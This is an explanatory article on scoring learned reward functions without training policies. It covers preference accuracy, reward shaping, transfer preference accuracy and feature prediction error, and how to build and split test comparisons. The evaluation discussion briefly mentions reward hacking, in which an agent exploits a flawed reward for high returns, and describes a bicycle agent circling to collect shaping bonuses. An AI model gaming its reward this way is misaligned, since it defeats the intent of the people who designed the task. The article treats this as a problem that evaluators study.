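# Evaluating learned reward functions without training policies, using transfer preference accuracy and related metrics

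## Learned reward functions and why they are scored without training a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number computed by a reward function. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For many real tasks, nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so researchers fit one to data, often to people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The result is called a learned reward function, or reward model. Researchers commonly evaluate it by training an agent on it and observing what the agent does. Other methods score the reward function directly, without training an agent.

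### States, trajectories, returns and policies

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, simulated a robot arm carrying a cup across a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. A *state* describes the scene at one moment, here with 97 numbers for the positions and rotations of the arm's joints and the objects. An *action* is a command that moves the arm from one state to the next. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, usually with the actions taken. In this task, it has 21 states, or 2,037 numbers, and leaves out the actions. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

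The *return* of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards along it:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. All steps count equally when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

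Bobu and colleagues defined the arm's reward using four features: the hand's distance from the table, how upright it holds the cup, its horizontal distance from the laptop, and its distance from the person. Each simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of these features. Someone with a full mug wants it far from the laptop, while someone with a single espresso may want it close by to keep the rest of the table free. The experimenter knows the weights, so a learned reward can be checked against the *ground-truth reward*. The learner gets only raw trajectories and answers to questions about them.

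### Fitting a reward to preferences

The questions are usually comparisons. A person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one, which yields a preference pair. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people clips of one or two seconds and got an answer every three to five seconds on average. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers A to

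$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)}+e^{G(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

where G is now the return under the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward gives 2 to a trajectory that steers round the laptop and 1 to a trajectory that passes over it. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Returns of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way.

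Training adjusts the reward network to lower the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pairs:

$$L=-\sum_i\left[y_i\log P(A_i\succ B_i)+(1-y_i)\log P(B_i\succ A_i)\right]$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. Christiano and colleagues labeled ties 1/2. In the example, the comparison adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss if the person prefers the detour, and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the person prefers the route that crosses the laptop.

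Under the model, human mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in return grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this assumption too optimistic and added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also regard the Bradley-Terry assumption as limiting. For labels from a language model, they drop the noise and require the preferred trajectory always to have the higher return.

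*Preference accuracy* is the simplest check on the result. The evaluator sets some labelled pairs aside before training (Bobu and colleagues kept 20%) and counts how often the learned reward gives the preferred trajectory, τ⁺, a higher return than the rejected one, τ⁻:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[G(\tau_i^{+})>G(\tau_i^{-})\right]$$

Random guessing scores about 50%. The highest possible score depends on the labels. If people answered according to the Bradley-Terry formula, even the ground-truth reward would match only 73% of the labels on pairs whose true returns differ by 1. Bobu and colleagues' simulated user always picks the trajectory with the higher true reward, so a perfect reward would score 100% there. The measure also ignores the size of the predicted gap, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 10. It is still the standard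 measure for language models too. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers there often validate it by looking at the policies that the reward produces.

### The usual test and its problems

That validation is the older and more common test. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three steps: learn a reward function, train a policy on it, and measure that policy's return under the known ground-truth reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, a rollout being a trajectory produced by running a policy. Christiano and colleagues tested their rewards this way and compared the results with those of agents trained on the real reward. For goals without a known reward, such as a backflip,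 they could only judge the agent by watching videos of it.

Training a policy shows the behaviour that a reward produces, which is the reward's purpose, but it is slow. Gleave and colleagues timed it on PointMass, a toy task where the agent accelerates left or right along a line. Training one policy took 16 minutes and 23 seconds, so five rewards with three training runs each would need 14,745 seconds, a little over four hours. A rough version of their own direct comparison took 17 seconds for the same five rewards. Every new candidate reward needs new training runs, and one run per candidate is not enough. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on each reward with five random seeds, took five saved versions of the policy from each seed and ran each version for five episodes, for a total of 125 rollouts per reward. The practitioners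 in their study revised their rewards more than 40 times on average, and the experimenters ruled out design tools that need a training run because participants could not have waited for it. Another problem in driving or medicine is that somebody has to let an untested policy act. One can estimate a policy's value from recorded data instead, but as Wulfe and colleagues point out, that still judges the reward through a policy.

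Besides taking time and money, training a policy to evaluate a reward function can make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good. A good reward looks bad when the training fails. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, list brittle algorithms, poor settings and chance as the usual causes of failure.

The best evidence of how much training choices change the ranking of reward functions comes from Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards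 by how well the agents did at the real task, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the agent's estimates. When they compared four training algorithms on 107 rewards, the six pairwise correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

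One reward function scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked out an extreme case, so these scores overstate the difference. Thirty further runs still showed a clear difference, with intervals of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C.

These numbers probably overstate the trouble for learned rewards. People wrote the 107 rewards by hand, and the 5,196 came from a grid of values, so neither set was learned. The task score adds up performance over all of training, so a reward that leads to slow learning scores lower even if the final policy is excellent. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, so some of the disagreement between discount factors is not training noise. The learning-rate result is harder to explain away because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal. The algorithms'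 disagreement about which of the 107 rewards were better is also hard to dismiss, since all of those rewards had the right optimal policy in easy layouts of the grid environment.

Testing a learned reward by training a policy on it can also make a flawed reward look correct, and this error is harder to notice. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks A first but C above B, the agent still goes to A, so the test misses the mistake. If A then becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Wang and colleagues add reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward to collect high returns. This should mislead only an evaluator who measures success by the flawed reward or another poor metric, because the hack would normally earn a low return under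 the ground-truth reward.

Gleave and colleagues encourage researchers to report a direct comparison of reward functions in addition to results from trained policies. They concede that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including their own, is predictive only for situations the test data cover.

### Why two rewards cannot be compared number by number

If a ground-truth reward is available, one might think of subtracting it from the learned reward and averaging the errors. This fails because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every return by 10 and leaves the best policy where it was. *Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

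$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can lead to a suboptimal policy.

This example has three states: the arm at the start, the arm halfway along a detour round the laptop, and the cup at its goal. The discount γ is 1, and the potentials are 2 at the start, 7 at halfway and 0 at the goal.

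| Move | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to halfway | −1 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 4 |
| halfway to goal | −1 | 0 − 7 = −7 | −8 |
| start to goal, over the laptop | −4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −6 |

Under the original reward, the detour returns −2 and the direct route −4; under the shaped reward, they return −4 and −6. The detour's return is higher by 2 in both cases, even though every number in the last column differs from the original and the second half of the detour now has the lowest reward.

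This is because the intermediate potentials cancel when the shaping terms are added over a trajectory of T steps, leaving $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be zero at terminal states. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ then remains, and the agent's actions cannot change it because it depends only on the starting state.

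Bonuses that do not come from a potential lack this protection. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle agent that receives a reward of −1 for each move on its way to a goal. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, with no penalty for moving back, then one move forward and one back give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this loop forever without reaching the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, the move back loses an extra 3, so the loop no longer gains reward. Klassen quotes a case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

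Shaping can also affect preference accuracy. If two trajectories start in the same state and both run to a terminal state, shaping shifts their returns equally and leaves the comparison unchanged, but it can alter comparisons between short clips. The two halves of the detour tie at −1 each under the original reward but score 4 and −8 under the shaped one, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the first half is almost certain to be preferred. The clips Christiano and colleagues used generally began in different states, so a reward could lose accuracy on such clips and still have exactly the right optimal policy.

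Skalse and colleagues show that even infinite data may not identify the true reward, because several rewards can fit the same preferences perfectly. They argue that this is harmless as long as all of those rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended use. A sensible distance between rewards should therefore be zero for any two that differ only by scaling and shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also sets out this requirement.

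### What a direct score needs

The scores that do without a trained policy differ mostly in what the evaluator must already have.

Preference accuracy and transfer preference accuracy (TPA), which Bobu and colleagues call test preference accuracy, require only preference labels. To measure TPA, the evaluator trains small networks for new preferences on top of an existing embedding (a vector that a trained network computes from a trajectory) and averages their accuracy on held-out pairs. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues use, requires the same kind of labels. It measures how closely a reward's ordering of trajectory pairs agrees with a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

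When the true reward is known, researchers can measure how far a learned reward is from it. EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues, DARD, from Wulfe and colleagues, and the family of measures in *STARC* (2023) all work this way, so they are mostly limited to simulated tasks and benchmarks.

When the correct ranking of a set of policies is known, one can check whether the learned reward ranks them the same way. Such a ranking is rarely available, so the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) of Wang and colleagues builds one from preference pairs, assuming that the preferred trajectories all come from an expert.

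## How transfer preference accuracy is measured on a fixed embedding

Transfer preference accuracy (TPA) evaluates the part of a reward model that stays useful when preferences change, whereas ordinary preference accuracy evaluates one learned reward on one set of preferences. In the cup-carrying task, Bobu and colleagues describe a user who wants a favourite mug kept close to the table in case it slips. On another day, steam from a meal interferes with the robot's perception, and the same user wants the mug carried high. The rewards for the two days are opposite, but both depend on the distance between the hand and the table. Once a network can compute that distance from the 2,037 raw numbers of a trajectory, a few comparisons may be enough to learn whether the user currently wants it large or small.

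Bobu and colleagues therefore split the reward model into two networks:

$$\hat R_k(\tau)=f_{\theta_k}(\phi(\tau))$$

The embedding φ turns a trajectory τ into a short list of numbers, six in the simpler of the two environments. The preference network f, with weights $\theta_k$, turns that list into a reward for preference k. Each preference has its own f, and all of them share φ. Since f outputs one reward for the whole trajectory, it doesn't need to be summed over time steps. This reward replaces the return G in the Bradley-Terry and accuracy formulas.

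TPA is a score for φ. Ordinary preference accuracy is enough to evaluate a single reward for a single fixed preference.

### Training the embedding

One can compute TPA for any embedding, including one from an untrained network. Bobu and colleagues used it to test their method, SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning), which trains on similarity queries. In each query, a person watches three trajectories and picks the two most alike. The person does not judge which trajectory is better, so in principle their answers depend on what they pay attention to and not on what they currently want.

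Training moves the embeddings of the two similar trajectories, A and B, towards each other and pushes the odd one out, C, away. The loss is

$$\ell(A,B,C)=\max\left(\|\phi(A)-\phi(B)\|^2-\|\phi(A)-\phi(C)\|^2+\alpha,\;0\right)$$

where α is a margin. Each query adds this loss twice, the second time with A and B swapped, because C should be far from both.

In a two-dimensional embedding with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), the squared distances are 1 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 2 between B and C. With a margin of 1, the loss that compares the first distance with the second is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the loss that compares the first with the third is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Moving C to (0, 2) raises its squared distances from A and B to 4 and 5, which makes both losses zero, so this query no longer affects training.

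### The procedure

The numbers in these steps are those of Bobu and colleagues.

1. Train the embedding on N queries (100 to 1,000), without any labels from the preferences that will serve as the test.
2. Freeze the embedding, so that later training cannot change it. Bobu and colleagues froze only SIRL in their main comparison, because the rival embeddings scored higher when training could still adjust them.
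3. Draw new test rewards, 20 in this case, each with its own weights for the four true features.
4. For each test reward, draw random pairs of trajectories, compute the true reward of both and label the higher one as preferred.
5. Split the pairs of each reward into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
6. For each reward, put a new preference network on top of the embedding and train it on M pairs (10 to 190) with the cross-entropy loss.
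7. Compute the preference accuracy of each network on its own test pairs, then average over the rewards.

With K test rewards and $n_k$ test pairs for reward k, the score is

$$\text{TPA}(\phi,M)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta_k}(\phi(\tau_{k,i}^{+}))>f_{\theta_k}(\phi(\tau_{k,i}^{-}))\right]$$

TPA depends on M, the number of labels for each new preference, so it is a curve rather than a single number. The left end of the curve, at only ten labels, matters most when a robot needs to adapt quickly. With more labels, a poor initial embedding can reach the accuracy of a better one if its weights are free to change.

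"Transfer" is more informative than the "test" in Bobu and colleagues' name for the measure, because the embedding was trained without the test preferences and the score measures how well it carries over to them. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use nearly the same test under a third name, reward accuracy. Their robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil past a stove. Their embedding consists of features that change with context, so the distance to the stove stops mattering when the stove is off. They train new reward networks for 10 held-out rewards and compare single states, whereas Bobu and colleagues compare trajectories.

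The networks in such tests are small. For their user study, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained four feature networks on a laptop in about a minute. TPA needs a separate preference network for each combination of test reward and value of M, but it doesn't require running an agent in a simulator.

Held-out preferences can still compare trajectories that were used to train the embedding. Bobu and colleagues drew both the similarity queries and the preference pairs from the same pool of trajectories. Their simpler environment is a 5-by-5 grid, where a trajectory runs through nine cells to the opposite corner and ends with the hand at one of seven angles. If the start corner is fixed and each move goes one cell up or across, there are 70 routes and 490 trajectories. A thousand similarity queries contain three trajectories each, so each of the 490 would appear about six times while the embedding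 trains. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoid this overlap by splitting the 10,000 states, 80% to 20%, before forming any pairs.

Two rewards with different weights can express the same preference. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues give each of three features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which makes 125 possible rewards. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) order every pair the same way as (1, 1, 1), which was among the training rewards of all their baselines. An evaluator who checks only that the weights differ could therefore test on a preference already used to train the embedding.

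### A worked example

Suppose the first test reward favours trajectories that stay far from the laptop. The evaluator trains one preference network on a trained embedding and another on a random one, then runs both on the same five held-out pairs. All the numbers here are invented.

| Pair | Trained embedding: preferred, rejected | Correct? | Random embedding: preferred, rejected | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
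| 1 | 1.8, 0.6 | yes | 0.7, 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.4 | yes | 0.1, 0.6 | no |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.7 | no | 0.4, 0.9 | no |
| 4 | 1.1, 1.0 | yes | 0.8, 0.3 | yes |
| 5 | −0.3, −1.2 | yes | 0.2, −0.1 | yes |

The accuracies are 4/5 and 3/5. The evaluator repeats this for two more rewards, each with its own networks and its own pairs:

| Test reward | Trained embedding | Random embedding |
|---|---|---|
| far from the laptop | 80% | 60% |
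| low over the table | 100% | 60% |
| far from the person | 60% | 80% |
| average (TPA) | 80% | 67% |

The trained embedding is 13 points more accurate on average but 20 points less accurate on the third reward, possibly because it dropped information about where the person is. The average alone doesn't show this loss, so the accuracy on each reward is useful too. The trained embedding got 12 of the fifteen pairs right and the other got 10, and fifteen pairs are far too few to support a conclusion.

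The random embedding scores well above 50% in this example. Real random embeddings can too, because a network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and the preference network can learn to use some of it. Comparing against 50% is therefore too weak a test, and a TPA of 70% means little without the score of an untrained embedding with the same M.

The meaning of the random baseline depends on whether its embedding is frozen. If it is, the preference network can use only the information that the random embedding preserves. Bobu and colleagues left it unfrozen, which makes the baseline an ordinary reward network trained from scratch. The gap between SIRL and Random in their results is therefore the gain from pre-training, in percentage points of accuracy, for a user who answers M questions.

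### Feature prediction error

Bobu and colleagues report a second score, feature prediction error (FPE), which involves no preferences. They freeze the embedding, add one linear layer and train it to predict the four true features of each trajectory, again with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. FPE is the mean squared error on the test part:

$$\text{FPE}(\phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m}\left\|W\phi(\tau_i)+b-\phi^{*}(\tau_i)\right\|^2$$

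where W and b are the weights of the linear layer, φ* is the list of true features and m is their number. If the layer misses the four features of one trajectory by 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, that trajectory contributes (0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.035. For features that spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting the average would give 0.083, so an FPE near that value would mean that the linear layer finds almost nothing.

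Computing FPE requires knowing the true features and their values for every trajectory. A simulator can supply the distance between a hand and a laptop, but no such number exists for a person's idea of a polite gesture or a helpful answer. The practical reason to have TPA as well is that people can still say which of two such examples they prefer.

The two scores are linked because the test rewards are weighted sums of the features. If FPE is zero, some linear function of the embedding equals the true reward, and the preference network only has to learn one weight for each number in the embedding. A low FPE therefore makes a high TPA possible, given enough labels.

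The converse does not hold, because FPE measures only whether a linear layer can recover a feature, and an embedding can contain a feature in a form that a linear layer can't recover. One of the four features in the grid environment is the absolute value of the hand's angle, which runs from −90 to 90 degrees. If an embedding stores the angle with its sign, and positive and negative angles are equally common, no linear layer can do better than predicting the average, so FPE for this feature is as bad as it can be. A preference network with a hidden layer can easily compute the absolute value, so TPA may drop only slightly.

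Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measure something similar, but they compare each learned feature directly with the true one after rescaling, without fitting a linear layer. They learn the features from comparisons, which determine only the order of the values. For example, a learned feature equal to the square of the true distance orders all states correctly but still has a sizeable squared error. They give this as a reason why the error stayed well above zero for some features, including the distance to the human.

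### Results in simulation

Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with four kinds of embedding in two environments, the grid and the simulated arm with the cup. The grid's features are the distances to two obstacles and a laptop, plus the angle. A grid trajectory consists of 19 numbers, far fewer than an arm trajectory. To create the arm's trajectories, they took the shortest paths between 10,000 random pairs of start and goal and bent them at up to three points.

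| Embedding | Training data |
|---|---|
| SIRL | N similarity queries, with or without VAE training beforehand |
| VAE (variational autoencoder) | unlabelled trajectories, which the network compresses and rebuilds |
| SinglePref | N comparisons from one simulated user who weighs all features equally |
| MultiPref | N comparisons divided among 10 or 50 simulated users |
| Random | none |

All the methods that use human answers had the same number of queries, but the effort was not quite equal. A similarity query requires watching three trajectories and choosing one of three options, while a comparison involves only two trajectories and two options.

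With enough queries, SIRL had the lowest FPE in both environments. Its lead in TPA depended on the number of queries, N. In the grid, 100 queries worked about as well as 1,000. With the arm, SIRL without VAE training scored no better than random at 100 queries, and because its embedding was frozen, more preference labels could not improve the embedding. Both versions of SIRL began to beat the other embeddings at 500 queries, and at 1,000 they led across both environments. VAE training beforehand helped SIRL in the grid but hurt it with the arm, where the VAE alone did very badly. Bobu and colleagues suspect that reconstructing trajectories is a poor training task when the input is large and its numbers are strongly correlated.

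The simulation favours SIRL in one respect. The simulated user answers similarity queries by computing the four true features and picking the two trajectories whose features are closest. The test rewards depend on the same four features, so SIRL gets error-free information about them. The preference-trained embeddings get information about these features only through preferences based on a reward that combines them.

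A TPA curve also omits the N queries used to learn the embedding, because its horizontal axis counts only the M labels from each new user. If an embedding took 1,000 queries to learn and saves each new user 100 comparisons, the savings equal the initial queries after ten users. The same curve would be a weak argument for learning an embedding if the robot has one owner whose wishes rarely change.

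The random embedding often beat pre-training on preferences, which is the most surprising result. In the grid, MultiPref with 50 users had a higher FPE than Random. Because Random could still change during preference training, the TPA results mean that users would often have done better with a fresh network than with one pre-trained on other people's preferences. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to features that merely correlate with the training labels, and conclude that starting from a wrongly biased embedding is worse than starting from scratch.

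A network trained with SinglePref could discard information needed to predict a new user's choices. If the training user weighs all four features equally, the network needs only their sum to predict that user's choices, so it can discard the separate values. But the laptop's separate value is needed to predict the choices of a new user who cares only about the laptop. Training on many users should prevent this, but when the total number of comparisons N is fixed, adding users leaves fewer comparisons from each. With 50 users, each supplies 20 comparisons when N = 1,000 and only two when N = 100. In the grid, MultiPref with 10 users had a lower FPE than either SinglePref or MultiPref with 50 users. With the arm, TPA did not rise steadily as users were added.

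Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found the same trade-off two years later. With 100 comparisons for pre-training, the strongest baselines were usually those trained on one reward or on ten. With 300, the baseline trained on 25 rewards was also among the strongest. Their own features beat the best baseline by up to 15% when each new reward came with 5 to 10 comparisons, and reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the comparisons. Their method starts from features that a person has already named, such as the distance to the stove, which makes the problem easier than learning from raw trajectories. All of their baselines were pre-trained on preferences, so the comparison doesn't show whether that pre-training was better than none, and the earlier result makes that uncertain.

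### Results with people

Real people are less consistent than a simulated user, so Bobu and colleagues repeated the test with ten participants. They used the arm but kept only two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, then 100 preference queries based on an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that makes it important to stay high above the table. They trained one SIRL embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with Random, the best realistic baseline in the simulations.

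For each participant, they trained a preference network on 70 of the 100 preference answers and tested it on the other 30, repeating this over 50 different splits. In a held-out variation, they trained the embedding on nine participants and tested it on the tenth, taking each person in turn. In a simulated variation, they replaced the human preference answers with error-free ones for ten rewards.

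SIRL had about half the FPE of Random, and its average TPA was higher in all three versions. Bobu and colleagues tested the differences in TPA with F tests, which compare the variation between two methods with the variation within each. The p-value is the probability of an F at least this large if the methods were equally good. The last column is calculated from F and gives the share of the total variation in scores associated with the choice of embedding.

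| Preference labels | F(1, 18) | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| participants, embedding from all ten | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| participants, embedding from the other nine | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| simulated | 16.11 | below 0.001 | 47% |

The held-out result, which matters most for transfer, was almost the same as the result with all ten people, so a new user gained nearly as much from the embedding as those who had helped train it. The statistical support is modest, because a strict correction for three tests would require p below 0.017, and only the simulated version meets that. Bobu and colleagues describe the effect as much smaller than in the earlier simulations. They attribute this partly to the interface, since some participants judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle.

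The held-out person was also only partly new, because the experimenters had told everybody which two features mattered and had assigned the preferences. The tenth participant brought a new weighting of height and laptop distance but could not bring a concern that the other nine had never thought of. Bobu and colleagues concede that they had almost "engineered" what the participants paid attention to. The participants were also all between 20 and 28, and most had a technical background.

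A later experiment on customising robots took its training data from 25 people and its test rankings from 42 others, in three modalities, the channels through which a robot can signal. Users who customise a robot explore the behaviours that interest them and pass over the rest, and these choices can serve as labels for training an embedding. In one modality, a random network tied for the best TPA. This is in line with the simulations and suggests that the value of pre-training has to be checked separately for each kind of behaviour, since a good average over several kinds could easily hide one where the training data added nothing.

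### What a high score means

A high TPA, clearly above that of a random embedding, is good evidence that the embedding contains the information the test preferences depend on, in a form that a small network can learn from M labels. How far this extends to other preferences depends on which ones the evaluator sampled. All 20 test rewards in Bobu and colleagues' evaluation are weighted sums of four features, and the similarity answers were based on the same four. An embedding could score close to 100% on this test and still be useless to someone who dislikes motor noise or wants the arm to move slowly near a child, because training did not encourage it to preserve information outside those four features.

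TPA is computed without training a policy, so it also doesn't measure what a robot would do with the learned reward. Random pairs mostly contain ordinary trajectories, whereas a robot that plans with a reward looks for the trajectory with the highest score. If a reward model orders 999 of 1,000 trajectories perfectly but ranks the worst one first, it misorders only the 999 pairs that include that trajectory, out of 499,500. Its accuracy is 99.8%, but a robot choosing among these trajectories would pick the worst one.

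In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) also trained policies. They trained an embedding of video images on 150 simulated rankings of three videos each, then froze it. Their reward is higher the more closely the robot's video matches a preferred video in the embedding. In one task, a simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. Policies trained on this reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as policies trained on the ground-truth reward. Policies trained on rewards built the same way from other embeddings succeeded at most around 10% of the time, as did policies trained on a reward network fit directly to the 150 rankings.

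Tian and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between each learned reward and the ground-truth reward over 100 videos. It was 0.59 for their reward and 0.38 for the directly trained network. With that amount of data, the direct reward was close to useless for training policies, a larger difference than the two correlations would suggest. Doubling the data to 300 rankings improved its policies. The experiment covers one preference for each embedding, so it doesn't test whether embeddings with a high TPA yield good policies for new preferences. Testing that would require training a policy for every test reward, which TPA is meant to avoid.

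A reward for a whole trajectory can also be of little help to an agent that needs feedback at every step. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a robot reward model with two outputs on a shared network, one that compares whole trajectories and one that estimates progress at each moment. The comparison output picked the successful trajectory over the failed one in about 96% of held-out cases, but the reward for reinforcement learning came from the progress output. On four tasks, agents that used the version with preference training had an average score of 19.4% over the course of training (the area under the evaluation curve), against 36.7% for a version trained on relations between levels of progress. The experiment shows that a network can rank finished trajectories very accurately while another output, computed from the same shared layers, guides an agent poorly during a task. It doesn't prove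 that accurate comparisons make bad rewards, because the comparison output was never used as the reward.

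## Choosing the test comparisons and reading the uncertainty

A reward model can be right on 95% of one set of comparisons and 70% of another, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of the test pairs. The score depends on which trajectories the evaluator chooses, how the evaluator separates test pairs from training pairs, how many labels are collected, and how the question that people answer is worded.

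### Which trajectories to compare

Random behaviour is the easiest source of test clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) made each clip for their simulated tests from a random starting state and three random actions. Random clips cover many states, but few show competent behaviour, so accuracy on them gives little information about whether a reward function ranks a slightly better attempt above a good one.

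Another option is to damage a good trajectory. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for robot videos partly on such pairs. The preferred clip plays part of a successful video forwards, and the rejected clip plays it forwards and then some way back, so the robot appears to undo its work. These pairs need no human labels, so they would also be easy to produce for testing. But a model could pass that test by detecting reversed motion, which would not help it detect that a robot had picked up the wrong object.

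Rollouts from policies of mixed skill are closest to the behaviour a learned reward has to score in use. Each test pair in *Event2Reward* contains a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, labelled by the recorded outcome. No pair compares two successes where one is slower or rougher. Such pairs are harder, and an evaluator needs them to choose between two reward models that can both distinguish success from failure.

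Easy pairs raise the accuracy of every candidate and shrink the differences between them. Suppose reward X is right on 80% of the hard pairs and reward Y on 60%, while both are right on 99% of the easy ones. If four out of five test pairs are easy, X scores 95.2% and Y scores 91.2%, which makes Y look excellent. Reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs avoids this. In a simulator, the difference in true return can measure how far apart the two items in a pair are.

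Data cleaning can make a test easier too. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 votes from users who compared two AI-built websites. They removed ties, pairs that differed in less than 5% of their characters, and votes from users who spent less than one minute or more than ten on the sites. The time limits probably make the labels more reliable. Removing ties and near-copies removes many of the hardest comparisons, so the resulting accuracies apply only to pairs of websites that differ visibly enough for someone to have a preference.

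Clip length also affects which errors a test can detect. Liang and colleagues represent every video by eight frames, because a model could otherwise use length as a stand-in for quality. However, clips of equal length cannot reveal that a learned reward is too high or too low by the same amount at every step. For example, suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, and the learned reward is 2 too high at every step. Each three-step clip gains 6, so the comparisons and the accuracy stay the same. But the agent now earns +1 per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues describe this problem for any task that can end after different numbers of steps. To detect it, the test set must include complete trajectories of different lengths.

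Some reward models take both trajectories as input at once, so their output can depend on which comes first. Rewards that score each trajectory separately cannot have this problem. The comparison output in *Event2Reward* was right 92.6% of the time when the successful trajectory came first and 99.3% when it came second. Chi and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

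### How to split the pairs

The simplest split assigns each pair at random to training or testing. This is unreliable when pairs share trajectories, and most unreliable when they come from rankings. Suppose a person ranks five trajectories from A (best) to E (worst), which gives ten pairs, and the evaluator holds out two at random. If one is A against C, the training set probably contains A against B and B against C. A reward model gives each trajectory one number, so any model that fits those two pairs must also rank A above C.

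On average, 53% of the held-out pairs follow from the training pairs in this way. A model that memorised a number for each trajectory and guessed on the remaining pairs would score about 77%, even though it could not judge a new trajectory.

Putting each whole ranking in either the training set or the test set removes this leak, unless a trajectory appears in several rankings. In that case, the evaluator should split the trajectories before pairing them, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did with single states. If 20% of the trajectories are in the test set, only 4% of randomly formed pairs contain two test trajectories, and the 32% that mix training and test trajectories have to be discarded.

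Even a clean split by trajectory tests only new attempts at familiar tasks. The test trajectories in *Event2Reward*, for example, come from the same ten tasks as the training data. An evaluator has to hold out people to learn about new users, as Bobu and colleagues did in one version of their user study, and hold out whole tasks to learn about new tasks. Liang and colleagues use one test set for familiar conditions and another with trajectories from six new scenes at three institutions.

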